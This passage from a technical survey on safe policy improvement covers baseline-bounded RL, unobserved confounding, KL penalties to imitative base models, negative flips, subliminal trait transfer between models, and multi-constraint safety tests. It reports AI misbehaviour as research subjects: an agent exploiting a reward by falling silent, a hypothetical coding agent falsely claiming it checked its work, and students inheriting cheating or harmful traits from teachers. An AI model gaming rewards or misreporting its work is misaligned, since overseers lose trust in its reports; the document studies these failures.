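For 25 states, 4 actions, $\gamma=0.95$, rewards of at most 1 and $\delta'=0.025$, keeping the extra term below 0.1 requires 25 million trajectories. The experiments used far less data and had much better results than this suggests. In random environments with 50 states, SPIBB did slightly better on average with the estimated baseline than with the true one. But on small datasets, SPIBB's worst 1% of runs were about as bad as the estimated baseline's.

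On the harder helicopter task, the true baseline has an average return of 2.27, but a neural network trained to imitate it reached only 1.47 with 3,000 recorded steps and 1.88 with 10,000. The table compares SPIBB and its soft version with each baseline, over 1,000 datasets of each size.

| Method | Average return, 3,000 steps | Runs above the true baseline | Average return, 10,000 steps | Runs above the true baseline |
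|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIBB, true baseline | 2.85 | 93% | 3.34 | 99% |
| SPIBB, imitated baseline | 2.29 | 58% | 2.97 | 97% |
| Soft version, true baseline | 2.99 | 99% | 3.54 | 100% |
| Soft version, imitated baseline | 2.48 | 76% | 3.30 | 99.6% |
| No protection | −0.77 | 0.1% | 0.25 | 8% |

So a poor estimate reduces reliability a lot when data are scarce, but much less with three times as much data. Even then, both methods did far better than the unprotected network.

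### Decisions based on information the data lack

More data don't help if the baseline policy relied on information that the records leave out. For example, a doctor may choose a treatment based on how ill a patient looks. Kallus and Zhou (2018) study this problem, called unobserved confounding, in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*. Their main example is hormone replacement therapy. An observational study suggested that it cut coronary heart disease by 40–50%, but researchers had to stop the therapy arm of a clinical trial early because heart disease had become dangerously common among its participants.

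In a small example, half of the patients have a mild illness and half have a severe one, but the records don't include severity. Doctors mostly give the drug to the mild cases.

| Patients | Given the drug | Recover with the drug | Recover without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Severe | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| **Rate in the records** | **50%** | **70%** | **50%** |

The drug lowers everyone's chance of recovery by 10 points, but in the records it seems to raise it by 20. Under the doctors' policy, 60% of patients recover. A learner trained only on treatments and outcomes will give everyone the drug and predict that 70% will recover, but only 55% will. SPIBB makes the same mistake however much data it has, because neither treatment is rare. Its theorem doesn't apply here because the theorem assumes that outcomes depend only on the recorded state and the action.

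Kallus and Zhou assume a limit $\Gamma$ on the influence of the missing information. Learning how a patient would respond to a treatment may change the odds that the patient received it by at most a factor of $\Gamma$. They then look for the policy with the largest worst-case gain over a chosen baseline, as Petrik and colleagues do for uncertain environments. In the drug example, the worst-case recovery rate with the drug is $0.7/(0.7+0.3\Gamma)$, and the best-case rate without it is $\Gamma/(1+\Gamma)$. If the baseline gives nobody the drug, the results are:

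| $\Gamma$ | Worst case with the drug | Best case without it | Guaranteed gain from the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden influence) | 0.70 | 0.50 | +0.20 |
| 1.2 | 0.66 | 0.55 | +0.11 |
| 1.5 | 0.61 | 0.60 | +0.01 |
| 2.5 | 0.48 | 0.71 | −0.23 |

The correct value of $\Gamma$ here is 2.5, which makes the method keep the baseline. With $\Gamma=1.2$, the method would calculate a guaranteed gain of 0.11 from the drug and switch to it, but the switch would actually lose 0.10.

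Kallus and Zhou prove that if $\Gamma$ is large enough and every kind of patient has some minimum chance of getting each treatment, the new policy is no worse than the baseline, apart from a sampling error that shrinks with the square root of the number of patients. The data can't show whether $\Gamma$ is large enough. One way to judge is to hide a recorded variable, such as age, see how much this changes the odds of treatment, and ask whether a missing variable could matter as much. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) derives tighter bounds and reports better results as the hidden influence grows, but it still has a parameter like $\Gamma$. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) extends the worst-case comparison to any given baseline.

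Distillation can have the same problem. A teacher that has seen the worked solution may write down the right answer without deriving it, so answering immediately looks effective in its log. No moderate $\Gamma$ covers this case, because the hidden solution determines which answer the teacher writes. Records of the student's own attempts don't have this flaw, since the student acts only on text that the log contains. The medical equivalent is a randomised trial, where hidden knowledge doesn't affect the choice of treatment.

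### Data mostly from a poor baseline

A poor baseline also produces poor data, which can make a pessimistic method too cautious. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) penalizes a new policy for departing from the action frequencies in the data. If a good action makes up a share $f$ of the records in a state and the new policy always takes it, the penalty is proportional to $1/f-1$. Reducing that share from 50% to 10% makes the penalty nine times as large, even though the action is just as good.

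Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning*, mixed expert and random behaviour on two simulated walking tasks. Each dataset had a million steps, and the random share ranged from 50% to 90%. CQL's performance fell as the random share rose, but its penalty may be only part of the reason, because the number of expert steps also fell from 500,000 to 100,000.

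Their remedy is to group similar records, train more often on the rare groups and relax the penalty. Rebalancing also changes the policy that a safety guarantee refers to. If 10% of trajectories come from an expert with a return of 100 and the rest from a random policy with a return of 0, "no worse than the data" means a return of at least 10. If the two groups are weighted equally, it means at least 50. But rebalancing adds no new expert records, so the sampling error stays large. Rare behaviour can also be bad, and giving it more weight would lower the return that the guarantee requires.

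### Replacing the baseline every round

Repeated training usually makes each new policy the baseline for the next round, so tolerances and failure probabilities accumulate. Over twenty rounds with $\zeta=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, the return can fall by 0.2 even if every guarantee holds, and the chance of at least one failure is 64% if failures are independent. The guarantee does not limit the loss in a round where it fails.

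To limit the total loss to 0.01 and the total failure probability to 5% over twenty rounds, we can divide both equally, which gives $\zeta=0.0005$ and $\delta=0.0025$ per round. By Hoeffding's inequality, the amount of data needed is proportional to $\ln(1/\delta)/\zeta^2$, so each round needs 800 times as much as before.

Comparing every candidate with the original baseline takes much less data. The tolerance can't accumulate, because each accepted policy is at most 0.01 worse than the same fixed policy. Only $\delta$ has to be divided among the rounds, which doubles the data needed per round. If the number of rounds is unknown, round $k$ can use $\delta/[k(k+1)]$, since these values sum to at most $\delta$. Round 20 then needs about three times the original amount of data.

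A fixed baseline doesn't protect later gains. If training has raised the return from 0.60 to 0.75, the next update could erase that gain and still pass. Developers can prevent this with another test that accepts a candidate only if it is demonstrably better than the current policy. This test has no tolerance for small losses, which could otherwise add up over repeated updates, but it will reject many harmless updates.

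These calculations assume fresh test data in every round. Training on a new log each round adds another difficulty, because the latest policy determines what the next log contains. Simão and colleagues leave sequential updates to future work.

### Staying close to an imitative base model

Language-model developers often use a KL penalty to keep a model near its base model, which learned to predict human text. They hope the trained model will avoid things that people would never do. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue that this can fail even if the people who wrote the text behaved perfectly.

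An imitator can't be certain that a person would never take some action, so it gives the action a small probability. Suppose that probability is one in 22,000, and the person would in fact never take the action. A policy that always takes it has a KL divergence of $\ln 22{,}000$, or about 10 nats, from the imitator, but an infinite divergence from the person. A policy can therefore stay within a modest KL divergence of the imitator while behaving nothing like the person.

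Cohen and colleagues turn this into a theorem about an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the data and favours those with shorter programs. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take any explanation of how the person behaves. It has a twin that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, and from then on predicts actions that earn nearly the maximum reward.
2. Before the event, no data can distinguish the two.
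3. The twin's program is longer by some number of bits, $\Delta$, mainly to describe the event and the reward. The imitator therefore gives the twin at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times as much weight as the original.
4. After the event, a policy can switch to reward-maximising behaviour at a cost of at most about $\Delta$ bits, or $0.69\Delta$ nats.

If the extra program takes 30 bits, the penalty for the switch is at most about 21 nats, however well the person behaves. This is dangerous if the reward is imperfect and nearly maximal reward requires bad behaviour, which Cohen and colleagues consider plausible for very capable systems. More training data help very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

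They also tested the idea on a real model, Mixtral-8x7B, with the trained agent playing a tutor and the base model playing a pupil. The agent was rewarded for how positive the pupil's replies sounded. Its total divergence from the base model over a 256-token conversation was capped at 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others. The agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the pupil counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward, and short exchanges leave room for more replies. Most of the divergence came from the initial switch to silence, and staying silent added little more. GPT-3.5 preferred the base model's tutoring in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat agents and 89% with the 20-nat agents.

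The experiment supports the claim that an agent can exploit simple behaviour that an imitator fails to rule out, while diverging little from the imitator. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't test the claim that behaviour with nearly maximal reward tends to be simple. It does give a practical reason to limit the total divergence and not only the average per token, because 20 nats over a 1,000-token response averages 0.02 nats per token.

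Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible explanation of a person's behavior gives it. For example, if three plausible explanations give two actions probabilities of (0.2, 0.8), (0.1, 0.9) and (0, 1), the imitator uses (0, 0.8) and asks a human for help the other 20% of the time. If the correct explanation is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. A policy's divergence from the person is then no larger than its divergence from the imitator. Nobody knows how to compute this imitator for a large model. A handful of models could serve as an approximation, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on one where mistakes could be catastrophic.

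In an online discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one commenter objected that if a system can work out what earns reward in a new situation, it can probably also work out what normal behaviour would be there. Someone replied that rewards can extend beyond normal behaviour, since we might happily reward a cure for malaria even if it involved steps no person would take. The objection has some force against the theorem, whose agent recognises reward perfectly in situations where the imitator is unsure what people would do. But the situation in the tutoring experiment was ordinary, and the imitator still gave silence enough probability for the agent to exploit it.

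Other work suggests that the outcome depends on the reward and on how one measures closeness to the base policy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty can work well if very large errors in the reward are sufficiently rare. If they are more common, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model. In the reward models they measured, such errors seemed to be rare enough. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) keeps the policy close to the base policy in the states it visits instead of its action probabilities, and finds that this can stop the policy from exploiting a faulty reward while the true reward rises. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a reward model trained to give low estimates where it is uncertain worked better without a KL penalty than with one.

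The argument also doesn't imply that imitation is dangerous by itself, because the base model almost never chooses the behaviour in question and only optimisation makes it common. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine six arguments that a very advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction, and conclude that all six are flawed.

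## Harms that the reward does not record

An update can pass a test of average accuracy and still make many individual cases worse. Suppose a new model corrects 500 of the old model's wrong answers on a set of 10,000 questions, but gets 300 questions wrong that the old model got right. Accuracy rises by two points, and a paired test easily confirms the improvement, but 3% of the questions now get a worse answer. An update that corrected 200 answers and broke none would have the same return.

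### Negative flips

In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) call a change from a right answer to a wrong one a negative flip, and they found many such flips even when accuracy did not change. Two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights both scored 78.3%, but on 10.4% of images one was right and the other wrong. Replacing one with the other would cause negative flips on about 5.2% of images.

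Their remedy, focal distillation, trains the new model to match the old one's outputs, with extra weight on the items the old model got right. When they retrained a network on ImageNet, a large image collection, this cut the negative flip rate from 6.4% to 2.4%, while the error rate rose from 30.3% to 30.5%. Averaging the outputs of many networks lowered the flip rate to 1.7% but used about 16 times as many parameters.

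*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to language models. It trains a small set of added weights to match the old model on tokens that the model in training gets wrong, and to match the new model on all other tokens. This removed up to 40% of negative flips when Llama 2 replaced Llama 1. Like focal distillation, the method reduces negative flips but doesn't guarantee a limit on them.

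Developers could also keep both models and send risky questions to the old one. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for a signal that identifies those questions, such as low confidence, and found none that worked across tasks and updates. When they sent 10% of questions to the old model, accuracy clearly improved in only one of the three cases they describe in detail (by 1.8 points), because the old model also gets some questions wrong that the new one gets right.

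In theory, one-sided clipping can't lower the expected score on any prompt, but that guarantee doesn't cover networks that share weights between prompts. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) tracked an 8-billion-parameter model during reinforcement learning with GRPO. Accuracy levelled off after about 100 steps, but the number of problems the model had once solved and now got wrong kept rising.

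Some flips are sampling noise. If a model answers every question correctly 80% of the time, comparing two of its own runs will show about 16% negative flips, meaning questions it got right in the first run and wrong in the second. Developers can avoid this by always taking the most likely token, as Sheng and Lu did, or by comparing success rates over several attempts. If they then find no flips in 299 randomly chosen questions, they can be 95% confident that the flip rate is below 1%.

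### Faults that don't affect the score

Suppose a coding agent earns a reward of 1 if its program passes a hidden set of tests. After finishing, it reports that it has checked its work, and 30% of these reports are false. The report can't change the test result, so true and false reports both have an advantage of zero. Even if the teacher never makes a false report, its correction gets a weight of zero, whether the weights are one-sided or signed. A plain forward-KL step with $\eta=0.1$ would have cut false reports from 30% to 27%, so the filter that protects the reward also discards a useful correction. The guarantee still holds because it covers only the reward, but it doesn't prevent false reports from becoming more common as a side effect of updates to other tokens.

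The outcome is worse if the fault raises the score. An agent that skips backups may have more time to fix its program, in which case making a backup has a negative advantage. The gate then blocks the teacher's advice to make one, as it blocked the advice to try a new method in the earlier example. Signed weights would make the agent even less likely to make backups.

### Traits that come with the teacher

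A teacher can also give the student a new fault. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a teacher's trait from seemingly unrelated data, which they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a student on the lists, and the student often named the owl as its favourite animal. The trait transferred when both models came from the same base model, but not between GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model.

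Their explanation is that two models with the same starting weights respond to training in related ways. If the student takes a small step towards the teacher's outputs on any data, the change in its weights also brings its other behaviour closer to the teacher's.

Later studies found the effect for more serious traits. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) modified a teacher to cheat at a computer chess game, then trained students on the teacher's number lists. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. After training on its numbers, a student answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names, but never for prompts with male names.

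On-policy distillation can also transfer traits, even though the student writes all the text. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to give harmful answers on one kind of task, such as medical advice. The students started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model and trained on either harmless everyday requests or maths problems. The table gives the share of test responses that were coherent but harmful, which was 6.7% for the original model and averaged 83.3% for the teachers.

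| Training method | Trained on everyday requests | Trained on maths |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Matching the teacher's full probabilities on its own text | 71.5% | 31.8% |

Distillation on maths alone more than tripled the rate of harmful answers to other questions. A score for correct maths answers would not have recorded this increase. Askin and colleagues also tried filtering harmful responses out of the students' training text before each update. They kept 80–85% of the responses, but the students became just as harmful as they did without the filter.

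A shared base model makes transfer much stronger but may not be necessary. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models for three animal preferences. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of trials with small models and detected some transfer between different models. They counted a student as affected if its preference for the target animal was stronger than that of every comparison student.

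| Teacher and student | Affected students | Median rise in the animal's probability among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

A teacher from another model family is therefore safer in this respect, but not guaranteed to be safe. Even with different starting weights and data order, the largest rise was 61 points. The risk is greatest with a specialist teacher trained from the student's own base model.

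Keeping the student close to its starting point may not help either. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for cats. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time when training could change all the weights freely, and 87% of the time when training could make only a very restricted kind of change. Penalties on the size of the change also strengthened the transfer, as did a stronger KL penalty in a related experiment with preference data.

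Targeted defences work better. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and Fan (2026) limited how far training could move the student in the direction associated with a known trait. This reduced the transfer of malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little loss of accuracy on the main task.

### Would an advantage filter stop the transfer?

None of these studies filtered the teacher's signal by advantage, so we can only infer what such a filter would do. It would probably weaken the transfer but not necessarily stop it.

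The filter determines which actions get a weight, but the teacher's probabilities affect the size of each weight. Suppose two ways of continuing a solution both have an advantage of +0.1. A teacher with a hidden trait gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, while an otherwise identical teacher without the trait gives each 0.4. The first teacher's weights are 0.06 and 0.02, and the second's are both 0.04. Both updates raise the return, but only the first favours one continuation over the other. If the student shares the teacher's base model, many small differences like this could move the student's parameters towards the trait.

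The bias from clipping noisy estimates adds to the problem, because it also pulls the student towards the teacher on tokens that do not affect the reward, where the trait is not penalised.

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) provides the closest experimental evidence. Student models wrote invented words or numbers, and a judge model with a favourite animal scored their responses. The judge influenced the students only through one score per response, and they never received its text or token probabilities. In 17 of 48 versions of the experiment, the students still showed a statistically reliable shift towards the judge's favourite animal. Removing only the part of the reward that depended on the judge's preference eliminated the shift.

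The effects were small, though. A typical shift changed the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7%, and the students' answers rarely changed. Kim and Choi also detected no transfer from judges built on other models. These rewards came from the biased judge itself, whereas rewards from a unit test or known answer would not reflect a preference for an animal. A direct test would repeat the experiment by Askin and colleagues with an advantage filter and measure harmful answers outside the training task.

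### Testing each harm separately

If developers can measure a harm, they can set a limit on it. In 2019 Philip Thomas, who also worked on the high-confidence test, and colleagues proposed Seldonian algorithms, named after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user defines a function $g_i$ for each harm, which is positive if the policy causes more of that harm than the user allows. The algorithm must return a policy $\pi$ that satisfies

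$$\Pr\bigl(g_i(\pi)\le0\bigr)\ge1-\delta_i\qquad\text{for every } i.$$

The high-confidence test can be extended to several constraints by requiring a candidate to pass a separate test for each one. For the coding agent, one constraint could limit false reports to 1%.

Each added limit increases the number of test cases needed. If developers want ten limits to hold at once with an overall failure probability of $\delta=0.05$, they can allow each limit a failure probability of 0.005. By Hoeffding's inequality, ruling out a two-point loss on a measure that hasn't changed then takes about 6,600 test cases, compared with 3,700 for a single limit. Ten separate test sets would need 66,000 cases, but one set is enough if every response can be scored on all ten measures.

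This division is stricter than necessary if the developers only want to decide whether to adopt one fixed candidate. To be adopted, a candidate that violates a limit has to pass the test for that limit, which happens at most 5% of the time if each test uses 0.05. The division is necessary if they also want to state ten bounds that all hold at once.

Either way, a harmless candidate has more chances to fail. If it passes each of ten independent tests 90% of the time, it passes all ten only 35% of the time. Assuming the baseline's scores are known, the table shows how many cases a candidate with unchanged scores needs for a 90% chance of adoption.

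| Tests | Cases per measure |
|---|---|
| One, at $\delta=0.05$ | 13,200 |
| Ten, each at 0.05 | 18,800 |
| Ten, each at 0.005 | 24,700 |

These tests cover only the harms on the list and the situations in the test data. A test with only male names would never have triggered the French replies that the student gave to female names. Feng and colleagues found that many students called "Qwen" their favourite animal when asked directly, but still mentioned the teacher's animal in everyday answers.

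### Improving several objectives at once

A learner can also take several objectives into account during training. One option is to add them into a single reward, but this doesn't protect each objective. Suppose a baseline always takes action A in a single state:

| Action | Chance of a correct answer | Chance of an honest report |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.7 | 1.0 |

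If honesty has a weight of 0.1, choosing B gives the highest combined reward but lowers honesty from 0.9 to 0.5. If honesty must instead stay at or above the baseline's level, the best policy chooses B 20% of the time and C 80% of the time. Accuracy is then 0.72 and honesty stays at 0.9.

In longer tasks, none of the returns can fall if the new policy's expected advantage over the baseline is non-negative for every objective in every state. In 2021 Harsh Satija and colleagues took a similar approach when they extended SPIBB to several rewards, and they tested it on a grid world and on hospital records of sepsis treatment. With limited data, each objective has its own tolerance, and unmeasured objectives still have no protection.

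### Shields against known dangers

If developers know which states are dangerous, they can forbid actions that are too likely to lead to them. Galesloot and colleagues combine SPIBB with a filter of this kind, called a shield. They use the data to calculate a range for each transition probability, then find each action's worst-case chance of reaching an unsafe state before the goal. The shield allows only actions for which this chance is below a limit $\theta$. With high probability, every action it allows is also within the limit in the true environment.

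This calculation assumes that the safest possible policy takes over after the action, and it leaves out risks already taken. Limiting the risk of each action therefore doesn't limit the risk of the whole policy. Suppose $\theta=0.2$ and an action has a 10% chance of disaster but otherwise leaves the agent where it was, with a safe way out. The shield allows the action every time, and an agent that takes it ten times has a 65% chance of disaster.

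The shield also changes the improvement guarantee. It first removes forbidden actions from the baseline and shares their probability equally among the allowed ones. SPIBB then compares the new policy with this altered baseline, which may earn less reward than the original.

The shield still helped considerably in simulations. In a maze with two moving ghosts, the worst 1% of runs with a shield had a better average result than the full set of runs without one, at every dataset size. When no action in a state met the limit, the experiments allowed the least dangerous actions, a case the theorem doesn't cover. The method also needs to know in advance which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible.

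### Certified training data

Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, put the guarantee on the training data instead of the policy. They study robots with a safety budget, which limits the total cost of unsafe events in a trajectory. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a model to score safety from comparisons of short clips, where the labels say only which clip is safer.
2. Use the average score to rank whole trajectories.
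3. Draw 200 trajectories at random, and label each one according to whether it exceeded the budget.
4. Use these labels to find a cut-off score above which at most a share $\alpha$ of trajectories are unsafe, with a failure probability of at most $\delta$. Then train a policy to imitate the trajectories above it.

The method uses $\alpha=0.25$ and $\delta=0.1$, and first tests the top 15% of trajectories. About 30 of the 200 labelled trajectories fall in that group, and the group passes if no more than about four of them are unsafe. If the group fails, the method reports that it can't certify the data and returns a cautious selection without a guarantee. A limit suited to rare, serious harms needs many more labels. With $\alpha=0.01$, for example, about 230 labelled trajectories would have to fall in the selected group, all of them safe.

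The method certified a selection on 4 of 15 simulated tasks. Its policies stayed within the safety budget on 12 of the 15, counting those from uncertified selections. Imitating only trajectories known to be safe also stayed within budget on 12 tasks, but required a label for every trajectory. Even when every label is right, imitating safe trajectories doesn't guarantee a safe policy. On one of the tasks where this approach failed, a swimming robot had an average cost of 37 against a budget of 20.

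Labels for unsafe content can also miss traits that a language model acquires through subliminal learning. The number lists that passed on cheating at chess, for example, contained nothing that such a label would have flagged. A certificate based on these labels could be correct for the whole dataset even if the student acquired the teacher's trait.
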